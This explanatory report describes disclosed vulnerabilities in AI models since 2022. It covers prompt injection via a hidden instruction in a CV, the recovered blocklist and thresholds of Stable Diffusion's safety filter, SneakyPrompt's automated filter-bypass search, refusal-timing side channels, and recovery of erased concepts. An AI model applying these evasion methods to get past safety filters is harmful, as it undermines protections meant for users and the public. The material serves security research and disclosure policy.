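# Case Histories of Disclosed AI Model Vulnerabilities Since 2022

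## What is a vulnerability in an AI model, and how is one disclosed?

A vulnerability in an AI model is a flaw, in the model itself or in the service around it, that someone could attack. Since 2022 researchers have found many such flaws, which let them make chatbots repeat private text from their training data, copy parts of commercial models, and get text and image generators to produce material that the makers meant to block. In many cases they told the vendor, the company that develops or serves the model, before they told the public, which security researchers call coordinated disclosure. The best-documented cases run from the 2022 reverse-engineering of the image filter in Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download, to the 2026 extraction of encrypted reasoning from three companies' models.

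### The layers of a hosted AI service

Most people use large AI models over the internet, while the models run on the vendor's own computers. Vendors build these services in layers, and a made-up example shows how each layer can fail. Suppose a private person's phone number once appeared on a web page, and a vendor collected that page, along with billions of others, to train a chatbot.

The vendor first trains a base model. It feeds a neural network enormous amounts of text and adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the network is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). A base model only continues text, and it memorises some passages word for word. If a user enters the sentence that came before the phone number on the web page, the model may therefore continue with the number.

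The vendor then puts the base model through alignment training, which teaches it to act as a helpful assistant and refuse certain requests. A user who asks for the number now gets a refusal. But the number may still be recoverable from the parameters, and an odd enough input can make the model go back to continuing text. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce something its training or filters should have prevented.

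The vendor places safety filters around the model. These are separate checks that scan the request or the answer and block what they detect. A filter that searches answers for phone numbers in the usual format will miss the same numbers written another way.

Programs send requests to a model and receive its answers through an application programming interface (API). Some APIs have also reported the probability the model assigned to each token. An attacker who already suspects a particular number could use these probabilities to check whether the model assigns it a much higher probability than random digits. The attacker then learns something private without the model producing an answer that a filter could block.

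Some vendors instead release open-weights models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. People who run a copy on their own machines can switch the filter off, and the vendor cannot repair copies that have already been downloaded.

A vendor can strengthen a hosted service by changing the model, for instance with more refusal training, or by adding tools outside it, such as a program that classifies inputs as allowed or forbidden. Parsons (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, quotes a British government warning that attackers can get past both. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, support the warning. The institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it examined, although it also found that the safeguards had improved, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025).

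### Vulnerability and exploit

The team that extracted training data from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in 2023 used a distinction from software security to explain why a quick fix may not last. A vulnerability is a flaw that could be attacked, and an exploit is a specific attack that uses it.

Their comparison was to an attack on a database. A careless program takes whatever a visitor types into a website field, pastes it into a command written in the database language SQL, and runs the result. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can add a command, such as one that deletes the table of users. That input is the exploit, and the careless pasting is the vulnerability. The site's operator could install a firewall that rejects every request containing the SQL words for deleting a table. This would stop the exploit, but the program would still paste visitors' input into its commands,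 and an attacker could get the same result with different words.

According to the researchers, ChatGPT's vulnerability was that the model had memorised training text and could stop behaving like an assistant. A filter that blocked their particular prompt would not have fixed either problem.

Developers can fix the database flaw properly by writing the query so that the database always treats the visitor's text as data and never as a command. Language models have no equivalent fix so far. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explained why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, using the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the candidate, and the model does so. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions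 hidden in material it reads, against its user's interest. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one run of tokens, and nothing inside it marks where instructions end and data begin. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and warns in particular against blocking known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

Developers can still reduce the risk. David C recommends limiting the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading, so that a model handling a stranger's email has no access to tools the stranger could not use. The injection may still succeed, but it achieves little. This is a mitigation, which means anything that blocks an exploit, makes it harder or limits its harm, whether or not the vulnerability remains. When a published prompt stops working, outsiders know only that the vendor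 has blocked one exploit. They have to try different inputs to find out whether the vulnerability has been fixed.

A vulnerability also need not have caused any harm. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting system, uses "incident" only for real-world events that have already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy, and defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident.

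### Coordinated disclosure and the 90-day window

Software security developed its disclosure practices long before chatbots. The finder of a flaw privately sends the vendor enough detail to reproduce it, the vendor prepares a fix, and the finder publishes after an interval called the notification window. The CERT Coordination Center, part of Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated such reports since 1988. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the process more loosely, as repeatedly asking what to do with the information and whom else to tell, until there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell.

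Disclosure raises the awkward question of who decides how long a vendor has to fix a flaw before it is published. Researchers at Google left this to vendors for more than a decade, according to Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team for finding flaws in widely used software. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came, while evidence grew that attackers were finding the same flaws. Project Zero therefore set a deadline of 90 days, after which it would publish whether or not a fix was ready.

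Vendors at first disliked Project Zero's 90-day deadline. The team published flaws in Apple and Microsoft software when the two companies missed it. In February 2015, the team added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a patch already scheduled, as MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported. The deadline seems to have worked. By late July 2025, the team had published 95 of 2,131 flaws before a patch was available, so vendors had met the deadline, grace period included, about 95.5% of the time. Other researchers, including some who study AI models, also adopted the 90-day deadline.

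Project Zero has changed its disclosure rules several times. From 2021, it waited 30 days after a flaw was patched before publishing the details, so that users could install the patch. In one example from Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the details of a flaw patched on day 47 are published on day 77. In July 2025, the team also began publishing the vendor, the product and the deadline's expiry date within about a week of each report, without the technical details (Willis, 2025).

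Under the current rule, which dates from 13 November 2026, the team publishes 90 days after the report, whether a patch came early, late or not at all. Silvanovich (2026) calls this "Full 90" in *Policy and Disclosure*. The interval falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The main exceptions are flaws that attackers are already using or that others have made public, and cases where the vendor asks for publication.

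AI prompted the change. Language models help attackers find flaws sooner. They also help attackers work out from a patch which flaw it fixed, so quickly that the 30 days of silence no longer protected users. The team itself now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. It is shortening the window in stages because vendors warned that an immediate cut would expose users to unpatched flaws.

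### What differs for a model

Part of the software security argument for disclosure deadlines applies poorly to AI jailbreaks. Google Project Zero defends publishing unfixed flaws because a typical report covers only one of the flaws an attacker must combine, and building a usable attack from it takes substantial further work. A jailbreak written in plain language may need no further work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, warn that publicly posting a powerful jailbreak lets people use it until the vendor reacts. This is a good reason for researchers to publish how an attack works but withhold the prompt.

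Model vulnerabilities also differ from software bugs in how they are fixed, because a programmer can often correct a bug in a few lines, but a model has no single line to delete that would stop a jailbreak from working. The vendor may have to retrain the model, which takes longer and can disturb other behaviour, or put a filter in front of it, which may stop only the known exploit. When OpenAI opened a reward programme for security reports in 2023, it excluded model safety issues because they are "not individual, discrete bugs", TechTarget reported.

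The same attack on a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, because models usually choose their tokens partly at random. Under the rules of OpenAI's safety reward programme, a prompt injection that hijacks a user's AI agent must succeed at least half the time to qualify (OpenAI, 2026). A mitigation may lower an attack's success rate without bringing it to zero. If a vendor cuts the rate from 60% to 5%, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts still has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). The value of such a mitigation depends on how often an attacker can try and whether the vendor notices the failed attempts.

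A vendor can update a hosted model for every user at once, with nothing to install, but outsiders can hardly see the change. Longpre and colleagues point out that users often cannot tell which version of a hosted model they are using, and that a flaw may be impossible to reproduce once the vendor has acted. A researcher whose attack stops working may not know whether the vendor repaired the flaw, blocked the prompt or replaced the model for unrelated reasons.

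One attack may also work on several companies' models, and the finder usually has to notify each company separately. In July 2026, the CERT Coordination Center began taking reports through the FLARE-AI system. The center's staff will arrange disclosure with the affected vendors when a report warrants it, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Most known cases predate that arrangement.

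### Reading a case, and the limits of the record

Six facts make one case comparable with another:

- Discovery: when the finders first saw the behaviour and when they understood it, which may be weeks apart.
- Notice: whom they told, on what date, and whether every affected vendor heard.
- Window: how long they waited before publishing, and who chose the length.
- Response: whether the vendor accepted the report, disputed it or did not reply.
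- Mitigation: what the vendor changed, and in which layer of the service.
- Later events: whether the change held when others tried variants, and whether anyone used the attack to do harm.

Many flaws are not publicly disclosed. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability. Some reports that reach a vendor get no substantive response. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, which works across many kinds of harmful request, and received only an automated reply. That report is publicly known because Barton-Cooper wrote about it.

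Secrecy agreements keep other vulnerabilities from being published. Both OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that draw out help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote terms that forbid participants to disclose what they find. Anthropic's terms forbid disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent. The two writers are campaigning for looser terms, and one of them sent the unanswered report, but they are quoting the companies' own wording. Anthropic has since opened a programme for jailbreaks that yield help with cyberattacks, which requires no secrecy agreement and lets finders publish once they have agreed the timing with the company.

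Ordinary software has a public catalogue of numbered known flaws, the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, but it is of little help with AI models. OpenAI (2025) generally does not assign CVE numbers to flaws on its own servers, where hosted models run, and excludes jailbreaks from its CVE policy.

The cases available for study are therefore the ones that someone was willing and free to publish. They probably overrepresent the work of academic researchers, who need publications, and underrepresent flaws that vendors found and fixed themselves. The dates usually come from the finders, who have an interest in showing that they gave fair warning, and a vendor's reply is often available only as the finders quoted or paraphrased it. Some cases can be checked against the vendor's own account or a later retest by someone else, but others have neither.

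## How was Stable Diffusion's image filter reverse-engineered?

In August 2022 the startup Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an open-weights model that generates pictures from written prompts. Its safety filter replaced some finished pictures with a black image. The developers published the filter's code but not the list of concepts it blocked. By October, Rando, Paleka and three colleagues had worked out nearly the whole list, as they reported in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022), a paper for a workshop on machine learning safety. Every blocked concept concerned sexual content, so the filter let violence and gore through.

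### How the filter works

The filter checks the finished picture, not the prompt. It uses CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns a picture or text into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers, and gives similar vectors to pictures and texts with similar meanings. For example, the vector for a photograph of a dog should be closer to the vector for the words "a dog" than to the vector for "a bridge".

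The filter compares vectors by cosine similarity, which measures how nearly they point in the same direction. For a picture's vector v and a concept's vector c, the formula is:

cos(v, c) = (v · c) / (|v| × |c|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. The result lies between −1 and 1, and vectors that point in exactly the same direction score 1.

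The release contained vectors for 17 unwanted concepts, each with its own threshold. The filter blocks a picture whose similarity to any of them is above the threshold. Three more vectors stand for "special care" concepts, which describe children. A match with one of these does not block a picture by itself, but it lowers all 17 thresholds by 0.01, which makes the filter slightly stricter when a picture seems to show a child. The filter therefore blocks a picture if, for at least one concept i,

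cos(v, cᵢ) > tᵢ − a

where tᵢ is the concept's threshold, and a is 0.01 after a special-care match and 0 otherwise.

In an example with invented three-number vectors, the picture's vector is (2, 3, 6), and an unwanted concept has the vector (6, 3, −2) and a threshold of 0.19. Both vectors have length 7, so their similarity is (12 + 9 − 12) / 49, or about 0.184. This is below the threshold, so the user sees the picture. If the filter also has a special-care concept with the vector (3, 6, −2), also of length 7, and a threshold of 0.20, that concept's similarity to the picture is (6 + 18 − 12) / 49, or about 0.245, which counts as a match. This match lowers the unwanted concept's threshold to 0.18, so the filter blocks the same picture.

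### Recovering the words

The release contained the concepts only as CLIP vectors, which can't simply be turned back into words. But anyone can guess a word or phrase, run it through CLIP, and compare the resulting vector with those in the release.

Rando and colleagues did this with a dictionary attack, a technique used to crack stolen passwords. A thief who has stolen scrambled passwords scrambles every word in a dictionary the same way and looks for matches. The researchers' dictionary combined the 10,000 most common English words with lists of offensive words and the names of body parts and large Reddit forums. They ran each entry through CLIP and compared the resulting vector with the stored ones. A similarity of 1 meant they had found the concept.

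CLIP vectors are easier to attack than well-hashed passwords because related words have similar vectors. An attacker can therefore use a close guess to choose the next one, which doesn't work with a good hash because similar words produce unrelated outputs. When no single word matched a vector, the researchers took the ten closest words and tried phrases built from them, which is how they found "naked breast" and "explicit content". The computation took about a minute on a graphics processor that rents for less than a dollar. The researchers also had to identify which version of CLIP the filter used, which was not in the documentation. They found it in proposed code changes that the developers had not yet merged.

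The attack recovered 15 of the 17 blocked concepts exactly, and two of the three special-care concepts. After the paper came out, the researchers learned that the full list was already public. It was in a code repository belonging to LAION, the nonprofit that had assembled the model's training images, although nothing there identified it as Stable Diffusion's filter. The list confirmed their matches and corrected their three remaining guesses. For example, a concept they had taken for "naked person" was "naked child". The complete list, with a lower threshold making the filter quicker to react, is:

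| Threshold | Blocked concepts | Special-care concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | sexual | |
| 0.19 | nude, naked, nsfw, porn, explicit content, uncensored, vagina, dick, fuck | little girl |
| 0.20 | areola | young girl |
| 0.21 | sex, 18+, nipples, visible nipples, naked breast | |
| 0.22 | naked child | young child |

("Nsfw" stands for "not safe for work", a common label for sexual or otherwise explicit material.)

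### What the filter got wrong

The filter let violent pictures through because no concept on its list covered them. The researchers also got sexual pictures past it by adding unrelated details to an explicit prompt. CLIP represents a whole picture as one vector, so the more else a picture contains, the further its vector can move from the blocked concept, even though the explicit part is still visible. Adding a concept for gore would have fixed the filter's failure to block violence, but not this weakness.

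The filter also blocked harmless pictures. When the researchers asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, every result scored above the threshold for "nsfw". The filter also classed some abstract art as nude. In *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, Boykis describes getting a black image instead of a dolphin, with no indication of which concept had triggered the filter. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), a paper on a different safeguard for the same model, left the built-in filter out of its measurements because the filter had a high false-positive rate.

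### Notice and response

No notification date or agreed disclosure window is known, so it is unclear how much warning, if any, the filter's developers had before publication. It is also not obvious whom the researchers should have told, since Stability AI announced the filter, the university research group CompVis shared the file of vectors, and the company Hugging Face maintained Diffusers, the code library that ran the filter. Stability AI's launch announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, invited suggestions for improving the filter but gave only a general contact address, with no separate channel for security reports. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* now lists an address for reporting misuse.

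Private notice would probably have mattered less here than for a hosted model. People running their own copy could already switch the filter off, so they gained little from the paper. The gap was riskiest for developers who had put the filter on a public website or bot and thought it covered violence. No vendor could have had a full list of these developers, so publication was the practical way to reach them.

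Stability AI is not known to have replied publicly to the paper, and the filter seems to have changed little. At the end of 2024, the Diffusers code still had slots for 17 blocked concepts and three "special care" concepts. That December, *DiffGuard* (2024) again reported limitations in the filters supplied with open models on Hugging Face and proposed a filter that checks text instead.

The model's page on Hugging Face did gain an explanation for the secrecy. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, which is undated, the contributor natolambert proposed a passage stating that the concepts were "intentionally hidden to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter", and the maintainers accepted it. A user in the discussion below asked for at least broad hints about what the filter detected besides nudity, but the thread shows no answer. Hugging Face's copy of the page for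 version 1.5 has the same passage. The filter later got its own page, CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, which lists both the developer and the licence as "More information needed".

Stability AI made a larger change to the model itself in version 2.0, released in November 2022, by removing adult images from the training data. Fortune (2022) described the new limits as a response to criticism of earlier versions. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, gave child protection as the reason, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. A model that has learned what both children and sexual images look like can combine them, so Mostaque thought an open model had to be trained without one or the other. Neither account connects the decision to the filter study.

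The data filter also removed many ordinary pictures of people, so users found people harder to generate. Two weeks later, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) announced a version trained with a less aggressive data filter.

Version 2 was also released without the old output filter enabled. In *Stable Diffusion v2*, a thread on the fast.ai forum, a developer who ran a picture-posting bot wrote that explicit images were still trivial to produce. The developer had to copy the filter over from version 1.5. Version 2.1 didn't enable the filter either, and when samulik asked about it in *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, the reply was again to attach the old one by hand. The new training data reduced the model's ability to draw sexual content, but developers who wanted to check the output still had to use the old filter, with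 its same 17 concepts.

Hugging Face did offer a broader alternative, Safe Stable Diffusion, a version of the model that steers away from unwanted content while generating an image. Its developers tested it on prompts involving violence as well as nudity, according to Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*. Hugging Face's *Ethical guidelines for developing the Diffusers library* (2023) listed it among the available safeguards and committed the maintainers to explaining their choices to users.

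### Was it worth hiding the list?

Rando and colleagues argue that developers should fully open and document their safety measures, as people in computer security generally do, so that outsiders can find and fix the gaps. They say that without documentation, people building on the model can't understand the filter's limits or prevent misuse of their own applications. For example, in a developers' handbook, Packt's *Turning off the model safety checker* wrongly says that the filter screens for violent content as well as sexual content. A reader who believed this and built a website for children would have had no protection against gore.

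Keeping the list secret did little to prevent evasion, because the open release had already given people most of what they needed. Anyone with the files could run the filter on as many pictures as they liked and read the scores without knowing any of the words on the list. Publishing the list does help people evade the filter, since someone who knows the concepts and thresholds can see at once what the filter ignores and adjust a picture until it scores just below the limit. But hiding the words mainly kept them from developers who read only the documentation.

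Secrecy makes more sense for a hosted service, where outsiders do not have the vectors, every test goes through the vendor's computers, and the vendor can close the account of someone who keeps probing. Even then, a vendor can state which categories a filter covers without publishing the exact terms or thresholds. The user in the Hugging Face discussion had asked only for the categories.

Ordinary code flaws in the same library have a clearer path to public disclosure. In July 2026, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026) recorded a flaw in Diffusers that let a downloaded model bypass the library's check on untrusted code, and rated its severity 7.5 out of 10. No similar entry is known for the filter's failure to cover violence.

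### Removing concepts from the model

Removing a model's ability to generate certain images is attractive for open-weights models because it leaves users no filter to switch off. Retraining from scratch on cleaner data is expensive, so researchers have also tried concept erasure, which adjusts a trained model's parameters to stop it from generating a chosen object, style or kind of scene.

Researchers have often recovered erased concepts from diffusion models. *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods For Diffusion Models?* describes an automated search that builds a numerical representation of a forbidden concept and then finds prompts that evoke it. The search requires no knowledge of the target model, and its prompts bypassed both erasure methods and the safeguards of online services. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) explains that some methods may only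 teach a model to avoid a concept while leaving the knowledge in its parameters, where the right input can still reach it.

*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) measured how much knowledge of erased concepts remained in edited models. In one test, the original model started a picture of an erased object or style and the edited model finished it. With the researchers' own erasure method, a classifier recognised the erased concept in 9.4% of cases. In a second test, which added random noise partway through generation, it did so in 7.0%. Older methods let the concept return much more often, up to 42.7% of the time. An attacker who has the original model doesn't need the edited one, so the first test is better evidence of leftover knowledge than of a practical danger.

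Thorough erasure can also damage the rest of the model. Two other methods designed to resist attack reduced accuracy on unrelated concepts to about 52%, compared with 81.1% for the new method. These figures come from the new method's developers, who had an interest in a favorable comparison.

Nudity is especially difficult to erase. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) attributes this to the many related ways to prompt for it. An erasure method that cuts the link between one word and the image may leave the links from other words intact.

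Vendors may also be unable to hide which concepts they have erased from a model. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) presents TRACER, a method that takes seconds to identify the erased concepts and estimate how many there are. It needs no list of candidate concepts and generates no images. It works from the changes that erasure leaves in the model, much as the 2022 researchers recovered the filter's hidden list from its stored vectors.

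Stability AI now combines several of these safeguards. Its transparency report for April 2024 to April 2025 describes filtering training data, testing models for harmful output before release, and fine-tuning them further if the tests find a problem. On its hosted service, the company also screens prompts and images and attaches signed metadata that marks the images as AI-made. Its openly released models do not add that metadata.

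Other companies that host open models choose their own filters. Replicate's *Safety checking* describes a filter that the company turns on for images made through its website with Stability AI's SDXL and Black Forest Labs' Flux. The filter is meant to catch violence as well as nudity, though Replicate warns that it can be too restrictive.

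## What happened when people found gaps in hosted image generators' filters?

Rando and colleagues read the code and stored vectors of Stable Diffusion's filter, but outsiders cannot do this when a filter runs on a company's own servers. They can usually only send a prompt and see whether they get a picture or a refusal. People have still found gaps this way. In 2023, a Midjourney user worked out some of the image generator's banned words, and university researchers built a program that got past the filter of OpenAI's DALL·E 2. That December, Microsoft engineer Shane Jones reported a way around DALL·E 3's safeguards, though Microsoft and OpenAI both denied that it worked.

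The university researchers and Jones reported the gaps privately to the companies, while the Midjourney user went to a magazine. In January 2026, users of the chatbot Grok made large numbers of sexualised pictures of real people, and its developer changed the product after a public outcry.

### What a refusal reveals

A single refusal reveals little about a filter, but a series of accepted and blocked prompts can show where its boundary lies. Suppose a user has one prompt that the service accepts and one that it blocks, and writes about 1,000 versions that change gradually from the first to the second. If the answer flips only once along the way, the user can test the middle version, discard the half that can't contain the flip, and repeat. Ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. With real prompts, a small change in wording can flip the answer back, so an attacker needs a more sophisticated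 search, but still only needs to know whether the service accepts or blocks each prompt.

When The Intercept (2023) tried prompts about abortion, DALL·E 2 replied only that the request might not follow its content policy. Midjourney's refusal included the banned word and a warning that anyone who circumvented the filter could lose access. A user could therefore find Midjourney's banned words by trying them one at a time.

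Julia Rockwell, a clinical data analyst in North Carolina, wanted a fun picture of a placenta as a gift for a friend who studies the organ, but Midjourney blocked the prompt. She then found other banned words and sent them to MIT Technology Review, which reported that Midjourney was blocking terms for the reproductive system. She is not known to have told Midjourney first.

Midjourney's founder, David Holz, called the ban a temporary measure against violent and sexual images while the company improved its AI, according to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023). Moderators watched how people used particular words and periodically changed the bans. PetaPixel also reported that the company's guidelines page listed the automatically banned words, and that other words from human biology were allowed. Rockwell complained that the filter blocked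 too much, but a word list can also block too little, because users can often describe the same picture in words that aren't on it.

### SneakyPrompt

*SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023), a paper for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, describes a program that automates the search for such words. The paper treats a filter as a boundary between allowed and blocked prompts. Prompts that produce similar pictures lie close together when CLIP turns them into vectors. If the boundary runs through a cluster of these prompts, some of them are allowed, and the program searches for one.

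The program starts with a prompt that the service blocks, replaces the words most likely to have caused the refusal, and sends the new prompt. If the service refuses again, the program tries a different replacement. If the service returns a picture, the program checks how closely it matches the original prompt, because an attacker has no use for a harmless picture. OpenAI had not released the version of CLIP inside DALL·E 2, so the researchers used a similar public version.

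Services charge for queries, and random guessing takes a lot of them. The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a score for each attempt and learns to repeat the choices that score well. The score r for query number q is:

r = the similarity between the picture and the original prompt, if the service returns a picture

r = −q / (10Q), if the service refuses

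Here Q is the maximum number of queries, which was 60 in the main tests. The penalty for a refusal grows with each query, from 0.01 on query 6 to 0.1 on query 60. With this guidance, the program needed an average of 9.51 queries to get past Stable Diffusion's built-in filter, compared with about 1,094 for random guessing.

The researchers had ChatGPT write 200 prompts for explicit or disturbing pictures. They tested six filters with Stable Diffusion and accessed DALL·E 2 through OpenAI's API. One of the six filters was trained to block cats and dogs so that the researchers could show results without offensive images.

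| Filter | Prompts that got past after a search | Average queries | Success when someone reused a working prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's built-in filter | 100% | 9.51 | 69.35% |
| List of banned words | 100% | 2.26 | 100% |
| Text classifier | 78.84% | 19.65 | 100% |
| Image classifier | 100% | 17.18 | 71.52% |
| Image classifier using CLIP | 100% | 22.28 | 69.71% |
| Cat and dog classifier | 99.43% | 17.25 | 59.25% |
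| DALL·E 2's own filter | 57.15% | 24.49 | 100% |

The average for the six open filters was about 96%. DALL·E 2's filter was harder to bypass, but the earlier attacks the researchers tried on it, including prompts from the 2022 study of Stable Diffusion's filter, had succeeded at most 1% of the time. An attacker who fails with one prompt can also try another, and 25 queries is not many. The text classifier was the hardest of the open filters to bypass. It was also by far the largest, with about 67 million parameters, and Yang and colleagues found that larger filters were generally harder to bypass.

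The last column matters for disclosure. A prompt that gets past a text-only filter will keep working until someone changes the filter. If the filter checks the image instead, the same prompt may fail later, because the generator starts from random noise and produces a different picture each time. DALL·E 2's 100% fits a text-only filter. If one person published a working prompt, others could probably have used it without searching for their own.

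Yang and colleagues notified OpenAI through its online portal and by email but got no response. They notified Stability AI in a video call, and the company said it wanted to develop stronger filters with them, but no filter is known to have resulted. The researchers do not give the dates of these contacts, so it is unclear how long either company had before the first version of the paper appeared in May 2023.

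The early version of the paper by Yang and colleagues included invented words that had made DALL·E 2 produce nudity and a murder scene. In November 2023 a journalist tried two of them, and neither produced such images, according to PetaPixel's *Researchers Say NSFW AI Images Can be Generated by Nonsense Prompts* (2023). OpenAI may have blocked the words or improved the filter, and it had also released DALL·E 3 the month before, so the test doesn't show why the words failed.

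Banning invented words would not have fixed the underlying weakness. In the final paper, the researchers added a filter to Stable Diffusion that rejected every prompt containing a non-English word, and limited their program's search to 10,000 common English words. The program then needed about three more queries on average, and its success rate fell by only a few percentage points.

### The Microsoft engineer's report

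Around the start of December 2023, Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, found what he called a security vulnerability in DALL·E 3, the model Microsoft used in its image tool Copilot Designer. He had been testing the model on his own initiative, and the vulnerability let him bypass some of its safeguards and create violent, disturbing images. He has not published the technique.

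Jones told his managers about the problem on 1 December, and they told him to report it through Microsoft's internal system for security incidents as well. The security staff replied the same day. As Jones later quoted the reply to GeekWire, they said that they monitored threats to Microsoft's network and user accounts, that the problem did not seem to affect either, and that he should try OpenAI's website. They closed the case. Jones submitted the details to OpenAI on 9 December and heard nothing.

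On 14 December Jones posted an open letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn, asking the company to suspend DALL·E 3 in its products and its API. He wrote that the vulnerability still existed that morning. OpenAI had received his report only five days earlier, whereas researchers often wait 90 days before disclosing a software flaw, but Jones left the technique out of the letter, which gave attackers little help. He also argued that the problem went beyond this one bypass, because the model's training data enabled it to produce such images and filters added afterwards were not enough.

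Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board, so Jones told his managers about the letter. His own manager soon replied that the legal department demanded he delete it immediately and would email an explanation. Jones deleted it. According to *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), his later letter to Microsoft's board, he repeatedly asked for the explanation and offered to help fix the flaw, but never received the explanation.

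In late January 2024, explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online. The news site 404 Media traced them to a Telegram group whose members used Microsoft Designer, among other tools, and shared simple ways around its safeguards. On 30 January, Jones wrote to two US senators, a member of the House of Representatives and Washington state's attorney general. He said the images were the kind of abuse he had warned about, and asked for a government system for employees to report AI risks without fear of retaliation. He later met staff of the Senate's commerce committee.

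Nobody has shown that the group used the technique Jones reported. Microsoft said it was unclear where the images came from, but that it had strengthened its safety systems "out of extreme caution".

Jones kept raising the problem inside Microsoft, and his 14 February post on an internal forum drew more than 70,000 views. On 6 March he wrote to a committee of Microsoft's board and to Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. He told the board committee that he had collected more than 200 worrying images from Copilot Designer. He had asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards. When Microsoft refused, he asked it to add warnings and change the Android app's rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+".

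Part of the board letter describes how Microsoft handled reports. The company's Office of Responsible AI received them through an email address that reached five employees. Jones received no tracking number and knew of no deadline for a reply. A senior leader responsible for Copilot Designer told him that the office did not forward reports about the product to the product's team. Jones compared this with Microsoft's handling of cyberattacks, which he thought was very good.

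### How serious was it?

Microsoft and OpenAI both denied that the technique worked. Microsoft told GeekWire that it had investigated and found that the technique "did not bypass our safety filters" in any of its image products. It added that a senior product leader had passed the report to OpenAI. OpenAI said it had investigated as soon as it received the report and reached the same conclusion. It also described further safeguards, including a filter on every picture before the user sees it.

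When Jones's March letters became public, Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft said it had recommended he use its "robust internal reporting channels". Jones had already said in January that he had used those channels and been referred to OpenAI.

Outsiders can't settle the December dispute without the technique or an independent test. The two accounts might be compatible. Jones claimed to have bypassed "some of the guardrails", so he may have beaten one check and made images that the last check was never meant to stop. This explanation is a guess that neither side has offered. The companies' denials also covered only the reported technique, and by March most of Jones's complaints were about other issues.

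Jones wrote that Copilot Designer added harmful content to pictures when the user hadn't asked for it. A request for a car accident could produce a woman in underwear kneeling in front of the car. Prompts about abortion rights produced demons and monsters, according to AIWI, a site that supports whistleblowers. Jones said the tool caught most gore and gun violence, but it still drew teenagers with realistic assault rifles.

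The evidence for this second complaint is better. Jones quoted OpenAI's October 2023 safety document for DALL·E 3, in which the company acknowledged that an early version sometimes made suggestive pictures, especially of women, from innocent prompts. Microsoft changed the product within days of his March letters. By 8 March the tool was blocking "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a reference to cannabis, and refusing to make the pictures of armed teenagers, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). It also warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations.

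In a statement quoted in HotHardware's *Microsoft Is Blocking Terms That Cause Its AI To Go Rogue*, Microsoft said it was "putting additional controls in place" but did not concede that Jones had been right. The changes suggest that the company considered at least some of the images unacceptable. But they mostly blocked particular requests without changing what the model tended to produce, and The Decoder noted that it still generated images of violent car crashes. Like Midjourney's ban, the new list also stopped people from making harmless pictures on the same subjects.

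### Timing the refusals

Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025), in *Exposing the Guardrails*, later found that the time DALL·E took to refuse a request showed roughly which filter had stopped it. A service can check a prompt for banned words almost instantly, but it can't check a picture until it has made one.

Villa and colleagues tried 25 words that DALL·E 2 always refused, then misspelled versions of the same words. DALL·E 2 refused the original words within a quarter of a second but took longer to refuse the misspellings, which suggests that the misspellings got past a word list and a slower check caught them. DALL·E 3's refusals usually came within five seconds, but a small group came at about 12.5 seconds, around the time a picture would be finished. Villa and colleagues concluded that DALL·E 3 probably had a filter for finished pictures as well as earlier checks on the text.

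This helps an attacker because a slower refusal indicates that the prompt passed the first filter and was blocked by a later one. A program like SneakyPrompt gets no information about how close a blocked prompt came to succeeding. If it also measured response times, it could use them to direct its search at the next filter.

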